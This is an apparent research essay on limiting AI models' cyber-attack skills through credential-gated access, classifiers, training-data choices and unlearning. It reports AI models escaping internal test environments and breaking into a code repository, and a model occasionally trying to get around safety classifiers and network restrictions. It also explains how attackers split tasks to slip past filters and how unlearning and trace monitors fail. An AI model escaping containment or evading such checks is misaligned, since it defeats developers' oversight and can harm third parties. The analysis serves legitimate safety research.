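The symbol ⊆ means that the user must hold every credential on the required list. The list for ordinary programming help would be empty, so anyone could get it. Advanced cybersecurity help would require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution, such as a work email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The system would refuse unverified users and tell them what proof they need. It would answer borderline requests but log them for review, and it would let verified users work without interruption while keeping records. It would refuse clearly harmful requests, even from verified users.

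Wybitul argues that requiring credentials also stops attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking questions. A filter has to let those questions through because legitimate researchers ask them too. With credentials, only verified users can get the answers.

The argument is strongest in a field like virology, where even the small questions are recognisably about viruses. In cyber, many of the small questions are about ordinary programming. Someone exploiting the image program could ask why a multiplication gives the wrong size, how a memory allocator arranges its blocks, and why a test file crashes the program in one place and not another. A classifier would probably put each question in the category that needs no credential. The developer could widen the restricted category to catch them, but programmers would then need an institutional credential to debug C code.

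Credentials are also an imperfect guide to intent, because an employee of a respectable company can misuse access and a thief can steal an account. OpenAI added protections against stolen credentials when it released GPT-6 Cyber. The risk grows with the number of approved people. In April, OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of verified defenders, while Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to 11 organisations.

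Wybitul admits that under the scheme users would lose some privacy and access would be unequal. Requiring proof of institutional membership would be a particular problem in security, where hobbyists and independent researchers find many flaws.

The paper also proposes a different kind of classifier, built into the model itself. A small module would learn from restricted material through gradient routing, and a trained gate would switch it on whenever the model needed that knowledge. The system would check the user's credentials when the gate opened. A separate monitor, by contrast, may be less capable than the model it checks and so miss things that the model understands. Wybitul presents the idea as theoretical and untested in large models. For cyber, it has the same difficulty as a removable module, because the gate could stay closed while the rest of the model found a flaw with ordinary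 programming skills.

### Defenders' objections

Many defenders say current controls hinder their work. Axios reported in August that the leading models often refused their requests. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has complained that classifiers block legitimate security work.

Refusals are a serious problem in this field because defenders often need to do what attackers do. A working exploit can show that a flaw is dangerous enough to fix urgently, and rerunning it after the patch shows whether the patch worked. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, put one of OpenAI's more permissive models on a mock power-plant network. The company's head of AI said the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that exposed settings controlling protective equipment.

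Vetting users hasn't ended complaints about guardrails. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue removes them for tasks such as incident response and vulnerability management (The Hacker News, 2026). But according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA, some researchers say the remaining limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails stripped out.

They are right that controls on a commercial model don't stop an attacker who uses another model. The controls are still worth keeping, because the best commercial models are better at attacks than the open ones, and attackers would want them too. But attackers' access to other models is a good reason to approve defenders quickly and then let them develop exploits.

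### What access controls cannot do

Access controls are easy to change. When Anthropic decided that ordinary users should be able to look for flaws in source code, it could adjust a classifier without retraining the main model. A developer who had removed the skill from the model would have had to restore it before users could do this.

The skill remains in the weights, though, so the protection lasts only as long as the controls work. If a classifier misses an attacker's request to Fable 5, the attacker gets an answer from the same model that vetted customers use. The controls are not part of the weights, so they offer no protection if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

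Controls on customers also don't affect what a model does inside the company that made it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code, as The Vanguard USA reports from CyberScoop. No customer had asked for this. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. A model with weaker cyber skills could make the same attempts, but fewer of them would succeed.

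## Whether training in other fields brings cyber skill with it

Keeping cyber practice out of training works only if the rest of the training doesn't teach the same skills. Claude Opus 5 became much better at exploitation without deliberate cyber training, but Anthropic changed too much between its models for outsiders to trace the gain to one cause. Researchers can see what carries over more easily by training copies of one model on different material and comparing the results. OpenAI described such an experiment on 20 November 2026.

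### OpenAI's two students

In a distillation experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Both versions started from the same pretrained weights, so any large difference between them should come from the training data.

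One student learned from what OpenAI describes as the content normally visible to users: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. If the teacher had repaired the image program described earlier, its visible answer might be a two-line check on the dimensions with a one-sentence explanation. The trace would also contain the explanations the teacher considered and dropped, the test files it planned, and its interpretation of each crash. A student could use those steps to fix a different bug, or to find one to exploit.

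Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, that student stayed ahead when it could use a lot of computing power on each answer. OKDIARIO adds that it led only at the highest amount tested, and that the other student did better with less.

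There are two possible explanations, both of them guesses. A student that has learned to copy long reasoning may use up a small budget before it reaches an answer. Reinforcement learning may also let the student given summaries work out the missing steps through practice.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That seems right if the copier stops after fine-tuning or can run the student model at length. But a copier who adds reinforcement learning and then runs the student with little compute would apparently do just as well with only the summaries.

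OpenAI also says that a student model trained on many of a teacher model's harmless coding and defensive outputs may learn skills that apply to offensive tasks. If so, the student could learn part of how to write an exploit even from a teacher that refuses every request for one.

The two-student comparison can't test this claim, because it measures only what exact traces add to summaries. Measuring what the harmless work taught would require the student's score before fine-tuning, but neither news report gives any scores. The reports also don't name the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the students had to exploit anything. The training material mixed programming with defensive security, so a student trained on programming alone might have gained almost as much, or very little.

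### What maths training does to other skills

Mathematics is further from security than defensive work is, so it gives a cleaner test of whether reasoning carries over. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at maths and that other developers had tuned for reasoning. They also tested the models on other kinds of reasoning, such as coding, science and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

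They measured transfer with an index:

relative gain = (score after tuning − score before) ÷ score before

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other field) ÷ (average relative gain in maths)

A negative index means the model got worse in the other field while it improved at maths. Most of the models gained little outside maths. Models tuned with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than those tuned on written solutions, whatever their size.

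These models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 maths problems. Two learned to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the team kept only solutions with the right answer. One of these two learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. The third copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives their scores in per cent.

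| Test | Base model | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
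| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The coding scores are the most relevant to cyber skill. Reinforcement learning on maths alone raised one copy of the model's coding score by 11 points, while training another copy to imitate long maths solutions lowered its score by 8. Both copies improved at competition maths by nearly the same amount.

Some of the other changes probably have little to do with reasoning. All three copies' planning scores rose from 10.7% to at least 65%, which suggests that the base model had often failed to answer in a form the test could mark. A score of 2.3% on spotting false statements looks like the same problem appearing after training.

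The planning jump also distorts the index. Applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 86 for the copy that imitated long reasoning, but the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. On either set of figures, both copies appear to have transferred well to other reasoning, though one got better at coding and the other worse.

### Learning from one's own attempts

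The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for ICML 2026, adds more comparisons. It traces the difference to whether the model is trained on-policy, learning from attempts it has just made itself, or off-policy, learning from text that came from elsewhere, such as a teacher's solutions.

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy and supervised fine-tuning usually off-policy, but supervised fine-tuning can also be on-policy, as when a developer has a model write several solutions and then fine-tunes it on the correct ones. The researchers found that on-policy training transferred better whether the training signal came from reinforcement learning or from supervised learning.

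The way training adjusts token probabilities may explain why. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises the probability of a token with probability *p*, the push on its raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*. A token that was already likely, with *p* = 0.9, gets a push of 0.1, while a very unlikely one, with *p* = 0.01, gets 0.99. A teacher's solution can contain many of these unlikely tokens, including some that reflect habits of phrasing unrelated to maths. The model's own attempts contain few of them, because it would write a token with *p* = 0.01 only once in a hundred tries.

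The reinforcement-learning method in this experiment, called GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each problem. It then compares each attempt with the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of five attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.2 and the others about −0.8, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all five fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore mostly strengthens approaches the model can already find some of the time. Practising maths this way is unlikely to teach a model a technique for escaping a browser's sandbox, but it could teach the model to check its work and abandon a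 bad idea, both of which are useful in exploit development.

Huan and colleagues found signs of this difference inside the models. They used KL divergence to measure how far each copy's token probabilities had moved from the base model's. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. On maths problems, it was 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 0.372 for the copy that imitated solutions written with thinking off. On instruction-following tasks, the values were 0.019 and 0.283. In the reinforcement-learning copy, the tokens whose probabilities had shifted on maths problems were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

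One prompt asked for a resignation email to a boss. In the reply from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, 14 tokens ranked differently than they did in the base model. In a reply from a copy trained by imitation, 158 did, including repeated uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively" that weren't needed in a short email.

The amount of internal change can't be the whole explanation, though. On tasks that need little reasoning, activations shifted by almost the same amount on average in the reinforcement-learning copy (36.9) and the copy that imitated long reasoning (38.2), yet the first kept its general abilities and the second lost many of them.

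Neither version of the study included security tasks. The results still matter for commercial models, because developers train them with a lot of on-policy practice, as Reflection AI did with Beam. If on-policy practice transfers best, ordinary coding training is most likely to bring cyber skill with it when it is on-policy.

### A security model trained partly on maths

Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which Cisco's Foundation AI team released in January 2026, combines security and general reasoning in one small model. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team started from a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights that had already received extra pretraining on eight billion tokens of security text. They then fine-tuned it on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over a quarter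 of these concerned security, and about a third were maths and coding problems. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on security, maths and instruction-following tasks.

The table compares the new model with three others of about the same size. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's general model from the same family. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct has the same security pretraining as the new model but answers without a reasoning trace. Qwen-3-8B is a general reasoning model from a different family. Scores are percentages, except in the attack-technique row, which gives an F1 score. F1 combines the share of techniques the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

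| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching flaws to their type | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 54.2 |
| The same, with recent flaws | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| Naming the attack techniques in a description | 13.2 | 35.8 | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Multi-step security questions | 33.5 | 36.4 | 41.1 | 39.5 |
| Broad security knowledge (SecEval) | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 88.6 |

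On the first three tests, scores rose more from Llama to the security model without reasoning than from that model to the reasoning one. In matching flaws to their type, for example, the first gain was about 17 points and the second about 5. Security training would account for most of the improvement on that test even if all 5 points came from general reasoning, which is unlikely given how much security material the last stages included.

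But Qwen-3-8B beat the specialist on SecEval and three other tests of general security knowledge, and came close on the multi-step questions. It had no comparable specialisation, so a good general model can evidently learn a lot of textbook security. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether Qwen-3-8B did so through better reasoning or broader pretraining.

Yang and colleagues also compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score for matching flaws to their type rose by 5.8 points, and its competition maths score rose by 10.2. They took this as a sign that the training built analytical skills beyond pattern matching. The multi-step security questions seem the best test of that, but the score on them fell from 44.0% to 41.1%. With only 200 questions, the drop could easily be noise, but it doesn't suggest that better maths brought better security reasoning. The coding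 score also fell, from 82.3% to 79.9%.

The largest gain was on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%, although the reinforcement learning had not targeted that test. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score mainly to poor instruction-following, so the gain probably came mostly from the model learning to answer as asked rather than getting better at combining facts.

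The team reported neither a version trained without the maths nor one trained without the security material, and they would have needed both to find how much general reasoning contributed. The tests measured classification and knowledge, so they don't show whether any of this training would help a model attack real software.

### Skills that stay with the manner of learning

A model may also learn a skill and then fail to use it when it has to behave differently. A researcher explored this in a small, informal experiment by training models on two tasks at once, each with a different behaviour. For example, a model might learn to answer questions about recent events in bold type and solve a table-lookup puzzle in plain type. The researcher then swapped the behaviours and measured the performance gap, which is roughly the share of the model's performance lost after the swap. A gap of 0 means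 the skill is fully available with the other behaviour, and a gap of 1 means the model can no longer do the task at all.

For the easy tasks, the gap was small when the behaviours differed only in formatting or in how confident the model sounded. It was larger when one behaviour was step-by-step reasoning and the other was a bare answer. A model that had learned recent facts while reasoning had increasing trouble stating them directly, although recalling a fact shouldn't need reasoning.

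On chess puzzles, the hardest task, even a change of formatting or tone produced a substantial gap, which widened late in training. Difficult skills may therefore be more closely tied to how a model learned them, but the evidence is weak because chess differed from the other tasks in several ways and the models often ignored the instruction to change their behaviour. All the training was also supervised, so the result might not hold for reinforcement learning.

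If exploit development behaves like chess, a model that learned to study crashes while acting as a careful debugging assistant might do somewhat worse when openly asked for an attack. This would be poor protection, since an attacker could present the task as debugging and get the debugging assistant's behaviour.

### A general method or a set of separate skills

These results support two accounts of what reasoning training does. On one account, the model learns a general method of breaking a problem into parts, trying something, checking the result and going back when it fails. This method would help with any problem where the model has the necessary facts, including attacks on software. The best controlled evidence for this account is the improvement in coding from reinforcement learning on maths alone, and the Opus 5 results also fit it well.

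The other view is that training improves a model's reasoning mainly in the field it was trained on. Most of the maths-tuned models that Huan and colleagues tested gained little in other fields, and Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning got better at maths but not at multi-step security questions. Some apparent transfer also occurs only because the model has learned to finish its answers properly.

Both can be partly true, because the results depend heavily on the training method. The poor average across more than 20 models reflects heavy use of off-policy imitation, which damages other abilities and could hide a real gain in reasoning. The reinforcement-learning result avoids that problem but comes from only one base model.

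The disagreement matters less for cyber than it first appears, because exploitation is closely related to programming. If reasoning gains stay within their field, a developer might safely train a model to be much better at algebra or chemistry. But few developers would leave out coding, which is among the things their customers want most. Finding a flaw like the one in the image program is mostly ordinary programming, so coding practice can improve it even if gains don't transfer between fields. It remains unclear how much that practice helps with the later stages of an exploit.

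### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The comparison suggested earlier for Opus 5, between cyber practice and ordinary programming practice, would show what cyber tasks add. To find out where the rest of the skill comes from, researchers would need more copies of the same partly trained model. One would practise maths, one ordinary programming and one exploit development, each with the same on-policy method and amount of computing power. A fourth would get rewards only for answering in the required format, so that researchers could subtract the kind of improvement seen on HotpotQA. They would also have to check the programming tasks for memory errors and similar problems, which would otherwise give that copy hidden cyber practice.

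All four copies would then try to exploit the same real flaws. The result for each field could be expressed as a share of what direct practice achieves:

transfer share = (score after practice in the field − score after format training) ÷ (score after exploit practice − score after format training)

The figures below are invented.

| Extra training | Exploits completed | Transfer share |
| --- | --- | --- |
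| Answer format only | 10% | 0 |
| Maths | 13% | 0.1 |
| Ordinary programming | 28% | 0.6 |
| Exploit development | 40% | 1 |

A result like this would mean that training in a distant field such as maths adds little cyber skill, but that training in programming adds more than half as much as practice on exploits would. A developer could then improve a model's maths freely but would have to assume that any improvement in its coding probably made it better at attacks too. If maths also had a share of 0.6, the general-method account would be right, and withholding cyber tasks from training would become less useful as models got better at any kind of reasoning. If both shares were near zero, withholding those tasks would work well.

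The researchers should score finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately, because Opus 5 did much better at the earlier stages. They should also test each copy with several limits on computing power, since the ranking of OpenAI's two students reversed when the limit changed. Fine-tuning each copy on a few exploits afterwards would show whether training in maths or programming had made the skill quicker to learn, even where it hadn't raised the score.

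As with a practical test of GRAM, small models would probably complete too few exploits for the scores to be meaningful. With a stronger model, one of the four copies would end up better at attacks, so the experiment would have to be run inside a company or government institute that can keep the weights secure.

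## Whether a model can work out or look up what was removed

Even if a developer keeps cyber skills out of every stage of training, the finished model could still get what was left out from text the user pastes in, from a search engine if it has one, or by reasoning about a problem at length.

### Putting forgotten knowledge back in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, set out the problem. Language models can learn a new task or idea from the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A user can therefore explain a forgotten idea to an unlearned model, which may then behave as if it had never forgotten it:

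M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, X is a set of questions about the removed subject, and the prompt contains the user's explanation.

The argument assumes that the model can reason with what it reads in the prompt, and that the developer has left the underlying ideas in place because other uses need them. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a tiger, defined as a big, striped cat, and a zebra, defined as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes the model's knowledge of tigers has to keep the concepts of size and stripes, or the model can't discuss zebras. A user can then reintroduce the concept of a tiger by defining it in one sentence.

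Filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, because a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training can still be given a definition in its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They expect those filters to be imperfect, since whether a request is dangerous can depend on its context. A refusal can also help an attacker by confirming that a recipe would have worked.

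Shumailov and colleagues' argument is most convincing for knowledge that fits in a document. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, could answer questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstracts. The argument is weaker for skills that people learn through long practice. A write-up of an exploit records what worked for its author, but it may not help much on a machine whose memory is laid out differently. The user also has to have the missing information and realise that the model lacks it. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from descriptions alone, and their paper is an argument rather than an experiment.

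### A password and a programming error

A model can regain missing knowledge by being given it, looking it up, or deriving it from general principles. Which of these works depends on the knowledge.

Suppose a company built the same administrator password, a string of 12 random letters and digits, into every router it sold, and a developer removed that password from a model. The model can't work it out by reasoning, because nothing else the model has learned makes one string more likely than another. Trying all 62¹² possibilities (about 3.2 × 10²¹) would take roughly 100,000 years at a billion guesses a second. But the model can get the password back from one line in the prompt, or from a web search if somebody has published it.

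The flaw in the image program is the opposite case. The model has the source code, so nobody has to tell it about the flaw. It only has to ask when the stored product of width and height would differ from the true one. Take a width of 2¹⁶ and a height of 2¹⁶ + *k*, where *k* is a small positive number:

true product = 2³² + 65,536·*k*

stored product = 65,536·*k*

The program reserves 2³² bytes too few, and *k* = 1 gives the dimensions in the original example. This calculation uses no knowledge of attacks. To prevent it, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of binary arithmetic, which is essential to programming.

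A model could work out some parts of turning the crash into an attack from how memory behaves, but other parts depend on details of a particular memory allocator, which it might look up or discover by running the program.

| Route | Router password | Flaw in the image program | Technique for getting past a defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handed over | One line is enough | The source code is enough | Helps, but the model still has to carry it out |
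| Looked up | Works if someone has published it | Works if someone has reported it | Works if someone has described it |
| Derived | Impossible in practice | Ordinary programming | Possible for some techniques, perhaps after many attempts |

A model can still search by describing its problem after unlearning has removed the name of the technique it needs, as programmers do when they don't know a name. There is little evidence on looking things up, though, because the main experiments on unlearned reasoning models didn't give them a search engine.

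*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard for unlearning, called deep unlearning, which requires removing enough facts that nobody could use a given set of rules to deduce the target fact from those that remain. If a model must forget that Ana is Ben's mother, it can't remember both that Ana is Carla's mother and that Ben and Carla have the same parents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backward from the target fact to decide which supporting facts to remove.

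Removing one fact from a family tree does little harm, but in the image program, the supporting facts are the ones that make a model useful for programming.

### Forgotten facts in reasoning traces

A reasoning model can leave a fact out of its answer but still state it in its reasoning trace. To study this, *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) taught a model with eight billion weights about 200 invented authors, using 20 questions about each, with written reasoning, and then tried to remove what it had learned about some of them. Because the authors were invented, the model couldn't look up or derive the facts, so any that reappeared must have stayed in its weights.

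One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but left its reasoning alone. When the researchers used it to remove 1% of the authors the model had learned about, the model scored 0.92 out of 1 for forgetting in its answers but 0.08 in its reasoning traces, because it still recalled the facts before claiming not to know them.

Training the model to reason hesitantly towards "I don't know" gave more balanced scores of 0.68 and 0.53. But when the researchers removed 10% of the authors, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.18.

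In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with real hazardous knowledge. They applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. Another language model judged whether each reasoning trace added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. After RMU, 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger model's did at least one of these, although the accuracy of final answers was only about six points above chance.

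This definition of a leak is broad. A model that rules out a wrong option by general reasoning may not have retained any hazardous knowledge, so some of these traces could show the model working something out rather than recalling what should have been removed. Either way, the trace is about equally useful to an attacker who can read it.

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, also applies RMU's random activations to the model's reasoning about the forget data. A further loss keeps the model's activations on a set of worked maths problems close to their original values. The table gives results in per cent for the larger model, which has 14 billion weights.

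| Version | Traces that leak | Correct final answers | Average on three maths and science tests | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without the maths protection | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

Unlearning the traces without protecting the maths nearly destroyed the model's reasoning. The smaller model's average on the maths and science tests fell to zero. With the protection, both models kept most of their reasoning ability, and the loss looked modest.

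In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) later found a problem that those scores had missed. They applied R²MU to the invented authors and asked open-ended questions. The model produced broken or endlessly repeating text on 95% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors. Wang and colleagues' judge had counted irrelevant content as successful forgetting, so gibberish could pass. The two results are compatible because a model can remain good at maths and still break down whenever a question touches on a forgotten subject. If cyber skills were removed, that might happen when a programmer asks about a memory error.

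Maccoby and Wang screen the model's reasoning trace without changing its weights. A small classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts the trace, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets it continue. In their tests, no answer leaked, and response times rose by 5.9% on questions about authors the model was meant to forget. The method also worked on indirect questions that combined several facts.

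Like other safeguards outside the weights, it suits only hosted models. It also works only if a classifier can recognise the relevant sentences. The name of an invented author's book is easy to spot, but "the product may not fit in 32 bits" also appears in ordinary debugging.

In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why unlearned models break down. They found that one common method, which trains a model against the forgotten fact, led the model to make things up because it shifted probability towards other plausible facts rather than towards a refusal. Their own method rewrites the model's traces that reveal the fact so that they become uncertain and end in a refusal, then trains the model on the rewritten versions. The model then has something coherent to write instead, but the fact may still be in its weights.

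Indirect questions can expose hidden facts even without a visible trace. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models, using questions that required different kinds of logical step. An unlearned model might fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality, for instance, but still name the continent his country is in. They measured how much of its accuracy each model had lost:

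forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

On Qwen3-32B, the largest model, NPO removed 59% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 16% on questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. For RMU the figures were 51% and 30%. The pattern reversed when RMU was applied to a smaller Llama model, which lost 22% of its accuracy on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions. A model that names the right continent probably still knows the country, so these results mostly show incomplete removal and don't show that a model can rebuild knowledge it has lost.

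### Reinventing a forgotten algorithm

The best evidence on whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge comes from computer science, which is close to cyber. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes making three small models forget 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, and then giving them problems that called for each one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to suppress recall, rewarding a model only when its answer was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, the three models showed no knowledge of the algorithm on between 90% and 96% of test questions.

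A model could run its code in a Python interpreter before submitting it. Each submission had to pass every test within a time limit based on the missing algorithm's speed. When a submission failed, a second copy of the unlearned model reviewed it and suggested what had gone wrong. For each algorithm, each model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with the general idea, and 128 with a step-by-step description in words. The table shows how many of the 20 algorithms each model recovered at least once, with its average success rate in brackets.

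| Model | No hint | General idea | Step-by-step description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 (30.1%) | 13 (38.8%) | 20 (72.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 (6.6%) | 9 (13.3%) | 16 (46.6%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 (35.2%) | 14 (40.5%) | 20 (73.2%) |

The first column tests whether a model can work out the removed knowledge, and the last tests whether it can use that knowledge when given it. Every model succeeded at least twice as often when given the knowledge. Without hints, all three models failed every time on nine of the algorithms, including the six hardest. They recovered 11 of the 12 easier ones.

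Results varied a lot between algorithms. The two models that reason at length rediscovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 56% and 88% of attempts. Neither found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, even when given the general idea, but Gemma got it working 88% of the time from a step-by-step description. Such a description was not always enough. All three models failed in more than 80% of attempts at Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network once, even when given the steps.

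Some of the successes may have come from memory, because the unlearning was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what these models could invent.

Some of the failures may have had causes other than lost knowledge. When the researchers left the weights alone and only stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, success still dropped by 19% to 39%, apparently because the models relied on the name as a cue.

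The unlearned models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones. The largest models can probably work out much more of what was removed, since Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that two human experts had dismissed as too complex. Opus 5's skill at finding flaws without deliberate cyber practice also supports this.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning seems to help a model recover things it can derive. The Qwen model that reasons at length recovered ten algorithms without hints, while the version of the same size that answers more directly recovered six. The two also had different training, so reasoning length may not explain the whole gap.

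Persistence had a more limited effect. Without a reviewer, the models wrote less after each failure and soon gave up. The reviewer kept them going, and in one attempt the longer-reasoning Qwen model worked out something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the 11th round. The reviewer raised success rates, but in the comparison with and without one, it didn't lead the models to work out any additional algorithms.

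The model could reveal more of the removed facts about the invented authors when it reasoned less. Yoon and colleagues forced their model either to skip its reasoning or to say that it could answer without thinking much. After one training method, the facts seemed completely gone when the model reasoned normally, but many came back when it didn't. The training had probably taught the model to express doubt in its reasoning trace, so without the trace it no longer expressed that doubt. Evaluators should therefore test an unlearned model both with no reasoning and with a lot of it.

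### Would GRAM still be useful?

The LessWrong reader who asked about re-deriving removed knowledge also asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually. The reply under the post by Roland and colleagues defended GRAM using the case of someone who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology so that it can work out how to build a bioweapon. According to the reply, a developer running a closed model could monitor that material and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Leaving the knowledge out also can't make the attack easier, because the attacker now has to pay for the model to read millions of tokens.

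This answer works well for virology but less well for cyber, where the model may need very little extra material to derive what is missing. The image program's source code might be 20 lines long, and a monitor would see the same 20 lines from an honest programmer looking for a bug. If the developer has published the weights, there is no monitor.

The reply also covered only learning within a prompt. Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights after release, could be harder to handle. If GRAM's core kept learning from customers' debugging sessions, it could gradually acquire cyber skill that stays on for every user. Routing those updates would face the same labelling problem as routing reinforcement learning.

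### What a delay is worth

Removal can be worth having even if a determined attacker can undo it, because it makes each success more expensive:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

As an invented example, suppose a complete model exploits a certain kind of flaw in 40% of attempts, at $5 an attempt, so each success costs $12.50 on average. Without the specialist techniques, the model has to reason for longer, which raises the cost to $20 an attempt, and it succeeds only 2% of the time, so each success costs $1,000 on average. A criminal gang could easily afford that once, but attacking 500 different targets would cost about $500,000 instead of $6,250, and might no longer be profitable. The attacker would also need about 50 attempts per success instead of two or three, which gives a company that watches its traffic many more chances to notice.

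A success rate of zero in an experiment doesn't mean that the model can never succeed. A model with a true success rate of 1% will still fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time. An attacker who can check results automatically, for example by seeing whether a program crashes, can run the model for thousands of attempts.

Existing measurements don't show how much effort a user needs to work out or look up what was removed. Shilov and colleagues counted the biology tokens needed to retrain a model, but that applies to an attacker who holds the weights and has suitable data. To measure the effort for someone who only uses the model, researchers would have to test versions with and without the removed skill on the same real flaws. They could run each version with no help, with a search engine, and with relevant write-ups in the prompt, and record the tokens, money and attempts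 that each success took. For a hosted model, they should also record how often monitoring caught the attempt.

Repeating the test with increasingly large reasoning budgets would be especially useful. If the weaker version catches up once it can reason for long enough, removal has only made the task more expensive, and that expense will shrink as computing gets cheaper. If it levels off at a lower success rate, it lacks something it can't work out by reasoning.

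The researchers should also record how much a person had to explain to the model. An attacker who has to describe a technique step by step, as Zhao and colleagues did for the hardest algorithms, must already know most of it.
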